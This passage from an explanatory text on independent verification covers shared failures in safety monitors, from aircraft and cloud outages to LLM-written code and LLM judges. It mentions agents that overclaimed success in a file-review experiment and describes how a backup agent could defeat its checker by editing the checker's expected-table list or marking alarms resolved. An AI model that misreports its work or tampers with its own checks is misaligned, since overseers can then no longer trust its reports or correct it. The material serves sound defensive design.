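But Boeing discovered in August 2017 that the alert did not work on more than 80 percent of 737 MAX aircraft, according to the House Transportation Committee's *DeFazio, Larsen, and Stanton Seek Answers from FAA*. The company decided to wait nearly three years and fix it when it introduced a new version of the plane. Boeing later explained that its display software had linked the alert to an optional gauge, so the alert worked only if the airline had bought the gauge. Tracing the wires from the sensors would not have revealed this dependence on the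 sales contract.

DeFazio and Larsen, two leading members of the committee, later wrote to the Transportation Department's inspector general that Boeing kept building aircraft with the inoperable alert and concealed the problem from the FAA, airlines and pilots for more than a year. So the people who relied on the alert could not allow for its absence.

It is uncertain whether a working alert would have prevented the crashes. It would have warned the crew that the sensors disagreed, but the crew would still have had to stop MCAS themselves, and according to the committee's report most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. The report, as summarized by Business Jet Traveler, found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, while federal guidelines assumed four. An audit of this check would have had to cover what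 the pilots knew and how quickly they could act, as well as the warning light.

### The dashboard that depended on S3

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had a similar problem at the last step of a check. At 9:37 a.m. Pacific time on February 28, 2017, an employee investigating a slow billing system for S3, the company's storage service, mistyped a command and removed far more servers than intended from S3 in Northern Virginia. Two parts of S3 had to restart completely, including the index that records where every stored object is. Other AWS services in the region that relied on S3 also failed.

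AWS publishes the state of its services on a status dashboard. According to Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), employees could not update the status of individual services during the outage until 11:37, because the console they used depended on S3. For two hours they posted updates on Twitter and in a text banner on the dashboard instead. The entries for individual services presumably still showed their status from before the outage.

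Unlike in the cases of the stuck ZooKeeper leader and the broken dump, AWS's employees knew about the outage, but the failure that caused it also kept them from reporting it on the display. A customer who looked at the individual entries saw the same thing as if the fault had been missed. S3 did not begin to answer requests again until 12:26, so the employees must have found a way around the dependency during the outage.

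The dependency was probably hard to notice because S3 was so reliable. AWS had not completely restarted either part in its larger regions for many years, so the console presumably had few occasions to fail in this way. After the outage, AWS changed the console to run across several regions. That protects the dashboard from the loss of one region, but a faulty update installed in all of them could still take down S3 and the console together.

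### Independent organizations with the same AI model

Separate machines don't help with the specification and staff rows, where the two systems share people's ideas. Having a second team write the watchdog's software removes some of that sharing, but DO-178B notes that any work completed before the two versions diverged can still cause errors in both. If both teams receive the same list and it omits a database, both programs will ignore that database.

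IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verifying systems and software, therefore deals with the organization that does the checking. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, summarizes its requirement that an independent verifier have three kinds of independence from the developer:

- *Technical independence* means that the verifiers did not build the system and form their own understanding of the problem.
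- *Managerial independence* means that a separate organization decides what to examine and when, and can report its findings without the developer's permission.
- *Financial independence* means that the developer does not control the verifiers' budget.

If the head of the backup team can cancel the restore test to save money, the test lacks financial independence. Boeing found the fault in the alert and also decided when to repair it and whom to tell, which suggests why managerial independence matters.

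In July 2026 Ghanem argued that two organizations can satisfy all three requirements and still share blind spots. They may license the same AI model, adapt two models from a common base, or use models trained on the same public code. According to Ghanem, a model tends to treat the kind of code it writes as normal, so when it reviews that code, it is less likely to flag the mistakes it is prone to make. For example, two companies might use the same model to write the backup agent's script and the restore test, and both programs might miss the invoices stored outside the database.

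Buying the second model from another vendor only partly solves this. Ghanem lists six things that two AI-based roles can share: training data, the model's ancestry, the training procedure and vendor, the surrounding tools and prompts, the method of verification, and the standard they judge the work by. Another vendor's model has a different training procedure and perhaps a different ancestry, but vendors train on much of the same public text and code. For AI systems, the audit should therefore split its single "code library" row into several.

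Ghanem supports the argument with a study of about 331,000 programs written by nine AI models. At least 62 percent of the programs had security weaknesses, and the models made broadly the same errors. This shows that models share mistakes when writing code, which is weaker than showing that they miss those mistakes when reviewing it. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has directly measured whether models that build, defend and test software all fail together, and presents the idea as a hypothesis.

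A strict auditor could object that the standard already covers the problem. If technical independence requires the verifiers to form their own understanding, a team that gets its understanding from the developer's model hasn't met the requirement. On that reading, applying the standard more strictly matters more than rewording it. Either way, an auditor who looks only at the contracts and the organization chart will miss the shared model.

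Ghanem recommends conventional tools where they exist, such as a program that detects memory errors by fixed rules. Such a program doesn't share a language model's tendencies, but it detects only the faults its rules describe and can't determine whether the specification itself is correct. A human reviewer can question the specification, but may lose independence by reading the model's verdict first. Ghanem therefore recommends that reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the verdict. In the audit, the model's verdict would count as input data for the reviewer.

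### How much separation is worth paying for

No watchdog can be completely separate from what it checks. The restore test has to read the file the agent wrote, and both programs probably depend on the same electricity grid. Koopman's *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* quotes the safety engineer Neil Storey: "complete isolation can never be guaranteed." Storey concluded that designers should rely on several independent safeguards rather than on one trusted module. The backup team might therefore keep the simple file-size check even after it has built the restore test.

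Separation also requires more equipment and can make the system less reliable. In a common safety design, two computers perform the same calculation and the system shuts down if they disagree. This catches nearly every fault in a single computer, but the system stops when either one breaks, so it stops more often than a single computer would. A system that has to keep running needs a second pair to take over, for a total of four computers. Running different software on the two computers in a pair can cause additional shutdowns, because harmless differences between their results may exceed the permitted limit.

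A distant watchdog also has less information about the system it checks. OmegaGen's checkers shared the program's memory and data, so they found stuck operations that outside monitors missed. Similarly, an outside firm that runs the restore test may not know that the shop moved its orders to a new table on Monday. The backup team can tell the firm, but then the firm's test depends on the team's account of its own database.

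Some shared components are harmless because their failure is obvious. If the agent, the restore test and the shop's website all lose power at once, customers will call within minutes. The shared compression library is acceptable in the case above because the damaged file fails to unpack. Replacing the library in the restore test could make the test worse, because a different program might open a file that the standard software can't, and the team would use the standard software after a real disaster.

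The team can therefore spend its money on the overlaps that would fail without anyone noticing. A separate database account and a daily all-clear message cost little and fix four of these six overlaps. A second data center on a different electricity grid would cost far more and mainly protect against a power cut, which everyone in the office would notice anyway.

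## Measuring how often two checks fail together

A dependency audit lists the ways the agent and the restore test could fail together, but gives no rate. The obvious way to estimate one is the product rule, which multiplies the two failure rates. Suppose the agent falsely reports "backup completed" on one night in 100. Suppose also that the team damaged several hundred old backups at random, and the restore test missed one in 100. Multiplying these rates gives one unnoticed bad backup in 10,000 nights, or one in about 27 years.

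The product rule assumes that the test misses the agent's real mistakes as rarely as it misses the team's random damage. The general formula is

P(both fail) = P(agent is wrong) × P(test misses it, given that the agent is wrong).

Suppose half of the agent's false reports come from nights when a new database was missing from the list that both programs use. The test misses all of those, so a bad backup goes unnoticed on about one night in 200. That is fifty times as often as the product rule predicts, although the team measured both failure rates correctly.

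### The beta-factor model

Safety engineers have the same problem with duplicated equipment. Suppose either of two pressure switches can shut down a boiler. Each switch with its wiring is a *channel*, and the protection fails only when both channels have failed. A switch can fail without anyone noticing, so a technician tests both every *T* hours and replaces any that don't work. Each channel fails in this hidden way at a rate of *L* per hour. The engineers want to know the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the protection won't work when the pressure gets too high.

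At *t* hours after a test, one channel is dead with probability about *Lt*, which averages *LT*/2 over the interval. If the channels fail independently, both are dead with probability (*Lt*)², which averages (*LT*)²/3.

The *beta-factor model* adds one number, *b*, the fraction of a channel's failures whose cause disables the other channel too. For example, a technician might set both switches to the wrong pressure. The other failures, at a rate of (1 − *b*)*L*, have to coincide by chance, while a shared failure disables the protection by itself:

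PFD ≈ ((1 − *b*)*LT*)²/3 + *bLT*/2.

Let *L* be 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour (about one failure in 57 years), the time between tests be one year (8,760 hours), and *b* be 5 percent.

| Arrangement | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| One switch | 8.8 × 10⁻³ |
| Two switches, if they failed independently | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two switches, *b* = 5% | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three switches, *b* = 5%, where a shared cause disables all three | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

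Only one in twenty of a channel's failures has a shared cause, but these failures account for more than four fifths of the PFD in the third row. This is why a third switch helps so little. Testing the two switches every six months would help more because it would reduce both terms of the formula, lowering the PFD to 2.4 × 10⁻⁴.

The model's weak point is the value of *b*, which is hard to measure because shared failures are rare. At these rates, one pair of switches has a shared failure about once in 1,100 years, so a company with 100 pairs would see one about every 11 years. Engineers therefore usually estimate *b* from a checklist of how well the channels are separated. Raising *b* from 1 percent to 10 percent raises the PFD from 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ to 9.6 × 10⁻⁴.

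Even independent switches are dead at the same time more often than the product rule gives. Squaring the average probability that one switch is dead, *LT*/2, gives (*LT*)²/4, but the correct average probability that both are dead is (*LT*)²/3. Both switches are most likely to be dead just before a test, so their failures tend to coincide even though neither failure causes the other and no single event causes both.

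### Difficult inputs

Two copies of one program fail on the same inputs, so *N-version programming* uses separately written programs instead. Several teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, all the programs run, and a voter takes the majority's answer. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models how such programs can still fail together.

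The model gives every input *x* a difficulty θ(*x*), the probability that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on it. For one particular input, two independently written programs both fail with probability θ(*x*)². To get the overall probability, one averages this over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, which measures how widely the values are spread. So

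P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The product rule includes only the first term, so it is right only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise its result is too low.

Suppose 1 percent of inputs are difficult, meaning that a program fails on each with probability 0.1, and programs never fail on the rest. An average program then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of all inputs. Two programs both fail on a given difficult input with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they fail together on 0.01 × 0.01 of all inputs, or one in 10,000. The product rule gives one in a million, which is too low because the first program fails only on difficult inputs, where the second fails with probability 0.1 instead of 0.001.

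Littlewood and Miller extended this model in 1989 to programs written by deliberately different methods, as Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, explain. Each method has its own difficulties, θ₁ and θ₂, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = (average of θ₁) × (average of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂.

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be difficult for both methods, and negative if inputs that are difficult for one tend to be easy for the other. If the two methods in the example had trouble with different inputs, the programs would never fail together. But this would only lower the rate of joint failure from one in a million, the rate under independence, to zero, while difficulties that coincide raise it to one in 10,000. A watchdog that works differently from the agent is therefore useful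 mainly because it avoids positive covariance.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Experiments can measure how much difficulty varies in practice. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known one. Engineers were already relying on pairs of programs at the time. Swedish railway signals, for example, turned red if two programs disagreed, which is safe as long as the programs don't make the same mistake.

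Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read radar reflections, checked 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

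Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct in more than 99.9 percent of cases. If their failures had been independent, even a few programs would rarely have failed on the same case. But eight programs failed at once in some cases, and the total number of joint failures was high enough to reject independence with 99 percent confidence. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, as one would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's model.

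The experiment involved one problem and mostly inexperienced programmers. It also counted a program as failing if any of its 241 results was wrong, although all but the launch decision were intermediate steps. So while it shows that nobody can assume independence, it doesn't give a rate of joint failure for other software. According to Almeida and colleagues, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) showed that better training, a stable specification and a cleaner development process can greatly reduce joint failures.

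### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment in June 2026 with AI agents in place of the students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

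Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115.36 expected if they failed independently. The excess was much larger among the 13 programs written in one language, Pascal, which failed together on 419 inputs when fewer than three were expected.

Most of these joint failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain them. Programs in all three languages and from several agent systems made this mistake. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs.

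Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took each group's majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group. Sixty-eight percent of groups never failed, compared with 56 percent of single programs.

The drop in the average makes voting look more effective than it was, because one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of all failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 each. The other two members of a group nearly always outvote the outlier, so much of the improvement comes from removing its failures. Voting did little against the shared mistake. Groups that failed at all failed on an average of 416 inputs, and none failed on more than 419, so nearly all of them seem to have contained at least two programs with the same geometry error.

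### Majority votes and pairs of programs

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared programs written by 12 models for 224 contest problems. For each pair of programs, they calculated how many failures the two should share by chance. If one program fails *F*₁ of *T* tests and the other fails *F*₂, the expected number is *F*₁*F*₂/*T*. With 30 tests, for example, a program that fails six and one that fails five should share one failure on average.

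On ordinary inputs, an average of 66 percent of the pairs shared significantly more failures than this, and the average was 72 percent on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. Majority voting raised average reliability from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. That was less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, and only about a quarter when one model had written the whole group. Combining different models helped more than combining languages, and varying the prompts made almost no difference. But no combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which reached 0.98. The most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97.

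The chance calculation assumes that all tests are equally difficult. Some are harder than others, so part of the excess in shared failures is the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described, which also occurs among human programmers. The results therefore can't show how much of the overlap comes from similar training. They may also understate how alike the mistakes are. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand, and on one problem 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns that mostly had the same underlying cause.

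Almeida and colleagues studied pairs of programs that fail only if both programs fail on the same input. Such a pair is more like an agent with a watchdog than a majority vote is, because one working check is enough to raise the alarm. On three small programming tasks, they compared programs written by 14 models with programs people wrote before LLMs were common. The table shows how many times lower the failure rate was for a pair than for a single program. If failures were independent, a pair of programs that each fail on one in 10,000 inputs would fail 10,000 times less often than either program.

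| Task | Failure rate of one program | Two human programs | Two LLM programs | One of each | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a number sequence ("3n+1") | 10⁻⁴ | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Whether a number divides a factorial | 10⁻⁵ | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

Mixed pairs did best in both rows, and a few groups of them did better than independent pairs would, as Littlewood and Miller's model allows. On 3,725 of the 5,000 test cases in the first task, the human programs failed about 43 percent of the time, while programs by commercial models failed about 2.5 percent of the time. But in the second row, even the mixed pairs got less than 1 percent of the improvement that independence would bring.

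Large improvement ratios can mislead. In the first task, pairing human programs with those of weaker models that run on a user's own computer gave a ratio of over 2.9 million. Almeida and colleagues point out that the human program was responsible for nearly all of this reliability. A team should also check how many faults its watchdog catches by itself. At such low failure rates, few faulty programs remain in the sample, and one kind of fault can determine the result. The models may also have seen solutions to these old contest problems during training.

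### Models that judge other models

An LLM judge fails together with an agent when it accepts the agent's mistake. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Simply counting how often two models agree doesn't work, because accurate models agree most of the time anyway. Two independent models that are each right on 90 percent of questions will be both right or both wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of them. A better measure is

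(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models agree on 91 percent of questions, the result is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.5. A result of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. Goel and colleagues refined this measure so that two different wrong answers no longer count as agreement.

They applied it to the multiple-choice answers of 130 models, which they sorted into five groups by accuracy. Within each group, they compared only models from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

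In another experiment, nine models judged free-text answers without seeing the correct ones, and all nine favored models that made mistakes similar to their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71 percent of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers to be correct but only 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Llama had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51 percent to 41. The preference remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This supports Ghanem's warning about relying on a different vendor.

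Nogueira and colleagues found nearly the opposite when models wrote programs: stronger models' failures were less like those of other models. Both findings may be correct, because a multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, while a program can go wrong in many ways. The weaker models shared simple programming mistakes that the stronger ones avoided. It is still unclear whether models make more similar mistakes as they improve.

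*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model is especially likely to accept its own mistakes. Six models answered questions about medical images and then judged proposed answers. When judging their own answers, they accepted 71.0 percent of the wrong ones. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. After adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each mistake was, all six models had higher odds of accepting their own mistakes than other models' mistakes, by a factor of 2.32 to 8.53. A model that accepts 60 percent of other models' mistakes would accept between 78 and 93 percent of comparable mistakes of its own.

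When a model's first answer was wrong and it answered the question again without seeing that answer, the new answer repeated the mistake or was compatible with it in 79.0 percent of cases. A narrower check worked better. The model first named a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative. It then examined the image for that detail without seeing either answer, and the proposed answer was accepted or rejected based on what the model saw. On average, this lowered the share of wrong answers accepted by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that relied on answering again. Looking for a recent order in the restored backup is a similarly narrow check.

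The 71 percent figure doesn't carry over to current agents. The six models were small ones that anyone can download, and in a smaller comparison, models accepted wrong answers much more often on medical images than on general ones. Ron and colleagues tested far stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but as programmers, not judges. Those two models are also older than the ones that overclaimed in the file-review experiment. The evidence therefore supports testing a judge on the mistakes of the agent it will monitor, but it isn't enough to predict how many of those mistakes a newer judge would miss.

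### Estimating joint failure from a few cases

Ghanem argues that independence is a property of a pair, since the same judge may share one agent's blind spots but not another's. He proposes a ratio to measure it:

ρ = (miss rate on the agent's own faults) / (miss rate on faults that someone else introduced).

A ρ of 1 means the two fail independently. A higher value means they share blind spots, and a lower value means the watchdog is especially good at catching this agent's mistakes. In the missing database example, the restore test missed 1 percent of the random damage but about half of the agent's own faults, so ρ is about 50.

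To estimate the ratio, the backup team needs two sets of bad backups, one that the agent produced and one that the team damaged without using the agent. It runs the restore test on both sets, and on some sound backups to check for false alarms. Ghanem recommends a separate ratio for each type of fault, because a watchdog may share the agent's blind spots for missing databases but not for damaged files. The team should repeat the measurement whenever it changes a model in the agent or the watchdog.

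The agent's own faults are hard to collect. At one false report in 100 nights, it would take the team 11 years to collect 40. Suppose the team has 40, and the restore test missed six of them, or 15 percent. The test also missed ten of 200 faults that the team introduced, or 5 percent, so ρ is 3. But with only 40 cases, the true miss rate for the agent's faults could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 30 percent. Even if the 5 percent is exact, ρ could be close to 1 or as high as 6.

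Seeing no joint failures is also weak evidence that they are rare. If *n* independent trials pass without one, the rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. After a year of nightly backups without a joint failure, the team can conclude only that they happen on fewer than about 0.8 percent of nights. To support the original figure of one in 10,000, it would need 30,000 nights, or 82 years. More tests don't always solve this problem. Even after a million inputs, Ron and colleagues could not calculate a correlation for 615 of the 761 pairs of programs in different languages, because at least one program in each of those 615 pairs had never failed.

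The team also needs a third source of information to recognize a joint failure. A common shortcut is to estimate the number of joint failures from the two checks alone. Suppose each check has found 20 faults, 16 of which both found. Each has then found 80 percent of the other's faults. If the checks are independent, each finds 80 percent of all faults, so there are 25 in total and both checks have missed one. But if a database that neither check examines contains ten more faults, the counts and the estimate stay the same. Knight and Leveson avoided this problem by comparing every result with their 28th program. The team can inspect a random sample of backups by hand, using the finance department's list of systems.

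Without such measurements, the only safe assumption is that the two checks could fail together as often as the more reliable one fails. A dependent check may still be worth having. In the example of the missing database, the restore test cuts unnoticed bad backups from one night in 100 to one in 200. A second restore test with the same list would barely lower that rate. Giving the first test its own complete list would bring it close to one in 10,000.

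## What happens when the watchdog and the system disagree

Suppose the agent reports "backup completed", but the restore test finds no recent orders in the restored database. Nobody knows yet which is wrong, and at midnight the agent will delete the oldest backup to make room. The team has to decide in advance how to handle such a case, and it has five main choices.

| Response | When it fits | How it can go wrong |
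|---|---|---|
| Log the disagreement and carry on | The reading is odd but may mean nothing | Nobody reads the log |
| Alert a person | There is time for someone to look | The person is too slow, or has learned to ignore the alarm |
| Restart the system | The fault is in the program's temporary state | The fault comes back, or the restart interrupts a healthy system at a bad moment |
| Switch to a simpler controller | The system has to keep running | The simpler controller takes over too late, or has the same fault |
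| Stop | The system is safe when it is off | A false alarm stops healthy work |

*Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) recommends diagnosing a fault only as precisely as the choice of response requires. It gives the example of Faultfinder, an early NASA program that diagnosed jet engine faults. An engine may fail in many ways, but only four responses were possible: do nothing, reduce power, shut the engine down, or discharge its fire extinguisher.

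A watchdog's response can do more harm than the fault it is meant to correct. On May 12, 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to regain control of their Airbus A300 when their displays went blank. The plane was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, and the display system's error check treated this correct reading as implausible and triggered a reset. Limits based on normal flight are most likely to be wrong in an emergency, when the pilots most need their instruments.

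In another of Rushby's cases, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London on February 8, 2005 stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps that move fuel between tanks. They compared their condition, and the healthier one took charge, but it had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. The backup systems didn't take over because the computers had not reported that both had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Rushby suggests monitoring the effect of the commands instead, for example by checking that the pumps run at least once an hour.

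### Stopping or carrying on

Stopping is the best response for a machine that is safe when it is off. A boiler's protection can cut the burner, and a train can halt on the track. Engineers call a system *fail-silent* if it produces no output after a fault, and *fail-operational* if it continues to work. An airplane's flight controls have to be fail-operational, at least in a reduced form, because switching them off would cause a crash. *Safety Architecture & Redundancy Patterns* (Koopman, 2025) covers designs for both kinds of system.

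A system that can't stop may still have a safe state to fall back on. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes airplanes that fly in a circle clear of obstacles and spacecraft that enter an orbit in which they won't hit anything. Both maneuvers give a person time to work out what happened, though the airplane will eventually run out of fuel.

Different parts of one system may need different responses. If a restore test fails, the watchdog should stop the deletion of old backups, since keeping them only takes up disk space. But it should not be able to restart the shop's database, which has to keep running. An engineer can then look for the cause in the morning.

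### Doer/checker and Simplex

Switching to a simpler controller requires more preparation. In the *doer/checker* pattern, the doer does the work, and the checker, a simpler component, can block its output. The doer can be too complex to verify, as long as engineers can verify the checker and whatever takes over when the checker blocks it.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with list sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a fast one. They run the fast program behind a small verified component that lets it rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. The component then checks in one pass that the items are in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list. The final answer is therefore always correct, no matter how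 the fast sorting is done.

Steering commands are harder to check because there is often no way to tell whether one is correct. Sha's solution is to ask only whether the simple controller could still recover the machine after the command. If it might not be able to, the system rejects the command. This is the *Simplex architecture*, which repeats these steps many times a second:

1. Sensors measure the machine's state, such as its position and speed.
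2. The primary controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, proposes a command.
3. The backup controller calculates a safe command of its own.
4. A monitor predicts where the primary controller's command would lead and whether the backup controller could still keep the machine safe from there.
5. If it could, a switch passes on the primary controller's command. Otherwise, it passes on the backup controller's.

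The monitor must intervene while the machine is still safe. Suppose a car is driving toward a wall at 20 meters per second and can brake at 8 meters per second squared. It needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 meters to stop, so at 24 meters from the wall a crash is already unavoidable. If the monitor makes a decision every half second, the car travels 10 meters between decisions. At 40 meters, the monitor can let the primary controller keep going, because the car will still have 30 meters left at the next decision. At 30 meters it can't, because the next decision would come at 20 meters, so the backup controller brakes and the car stops 5 meters from the wall.

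The designer also has to decide when the primary controller gets control back. An *unlatched* switch returns control as soon as the danger has passed. This interrupts the work as little as possible, but the two controllers may alternate rapidly and wear out the brakes. A *latched* switch leaves the backup controller in charge until another condition is met, such as a person approving the return.

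The U.S. Air Force's F-16 fighters have a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in which the pilot is the primary controller. The backup controller can perform only one maneuver, which is to roll the wings level and pull up hard. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The plane dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS then pulled the plane out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

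A fallback can also be an older design with a long record. The Boeing 777's normal flight controller was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws developed for the 747. Sha describes those laws as simple, reliable and well understood, and writes that the normal controller should keep the plane within conditions the secondary one can handle.

### When the doer can overrule the checker

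A simple checker is usually more cautious than the doer. In a self-driving car, it may keep such a wide margin around obstacles that the car can't enter a narrow alley it would fit through. Designers may then be tempted to let the driving software override the checker when the software calculates that the alley is safe. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety*, warn against this because a faulty doer could then override the checker while doing something dangerous.

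A timer interrupt can keep sending the doer's heartbeat after most of its software has crashed, much as one kept reloading the watchdog in Barr's account of the Toyota software. Engineers therefore can't count on a faulty doer to go silent, although defenders of designs that let the doer override the checker usually argue that its self-test will fail or its heartbeat will stop. Engineers have to verify such a doer to the same standard as the checker, which defeats the purpose of having a checker. The alternatives are to build and verify a more complex checker or to keep the system out of situations, such as the alley, that the simpler checker can't handle.

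Koopman and colleagues recommend assuming, as a thought experiment, that the doer is malicious, knows every detail of the design and tries to cause as much harm as possible. If it could succeed, it is part of the safety system, even if the design diagram shows it as separate. The backup agent fails this check if it can edit the restore test's list of expected tables, mark an alarm as resolved or delete old backups without a pass from the restore test.

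Auto GCAS deliberately lets the pilot, who is the doer, overrule the checker by interrupting a recovery or switching the system off. By Koopman and colleagues' test, this makes the pilot part of the safety system. That role is easier to accept for a trained pilot, who is already responsible for the plane, than for unverified software. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch also helped pilots trust the system.

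### A guard that has to see the road

A checker needs reliable information about the world, which is sometimes easy to get. For a drone that must stay inside a fixed area, a conventional navigation system is enough. But a self-driving car's checker needs the positions of pedestrians, and the software that recognizes them in camera images relies on machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that even a perfectly verified checker is no help if its information about the road is wrong. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, the checker will approve a path that would hit them.

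In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle, "other" and "unknown", so it never correctly predicted her path. Bloomfield and Rushby write that cars now use better methods of combining sensor data, but that nobody knows how to guarantee the results.

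One alternative is a simple emergency brake that reacts to any large object ahead without needing to recognize it. Engineers can verify this brake by conventional means, but it brakes abruptly and covers only some dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency brakes helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. A more capable guard would need machine learning, which would make it much harder to verify.

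One proposal is to combine the two approaches, as nuclear plants do. A plant has a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that intervenes when conditions drift from normal, and a simple, thoroughly verified shutdown system. In a car, a second AI system with its own perception could serve as the limitation system. For example, the main system might misclassify an obstacle as a cardboard box and plan to drive over it. The second system, which doesn't classify objects, could change lanes before the emergency brake was needed.

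This would make hard braking rarer, but the guarantee would still cover only the dangers that the simple brake can detect. Both AI systems might also misread the same unusual scene. Where possible, it may be better to make the task easier. For instance, a shuttle bus on its own fenced track doesn't need to recognize pedestrians in traffic.

### Combining several monitors

If one monitor is too unreliable, a designer can use several and decide how many must raise the alarm before the system acts. Suppose each monitor misses 10 percent of faults and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of checks on a healthy system. If the monitors fail independently, the combined rates are as follows:

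| Rule for acting | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Either of two | 0.1² = 0.01 | 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199 |
| Both of two | 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 | 0.01² = 0.0001 |
| At least two of three | 0.028 | 0.0003 |

The two-of-three rule misses a fault when exactly two monitors miss it, which can happen in three ways, or when all three do. Its miss rate is therefore 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. The same calculation gives a false alarm rate of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. Both rates are lower than a single monitor's, but the rule requires two more monitors. If the monitors always missed the same faults, however, every rule in the table would have a miss rate of 0.1, the same as a single monitor's.

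The choice between the two-monitor rules depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If one check in 1,000 is made on a faulty system, acting on either alarm instead of requiring both would catch 180 more faults per million checks and cause about 19,800 more false alarms, or 110 for each extra fault caught. Acting on either is worthwhile only if a missed fault does more than 110 times as much harm as a false alarm. An elevator door easily meets this condition, since a person it fails to detect may be injured, while reopening for no reason delays passengers by a few seconds.

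Amazon's Route 53, which directs users to working servers, favors keeping servers in use. AWS's *How Amazon Route 53 averts failover problems* explains that checkers in different regions may disagree when part of the internet is cut off. Route 53 therefore treats a server as healthy even if only some of the checkers it can reach find it healthy. This avoids removing a server because of one region's network trouble, but may leave users in that region with a server they can't reach, which is a gray failure.

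### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose one check in 1,000 involves a fault, and the monitor detects 95 percent of faults but raises a false alarm in 1 percent of checks on a healthy system. In 100,000 checks, it detects 95 of the 100 faults and raises 999 false alarms in the other 99,900 checks. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9 percent, are real. If every alarm triggered an automatic restart, the monitor would interrupt a healthy system more than ten times for every faulty one it restarted.

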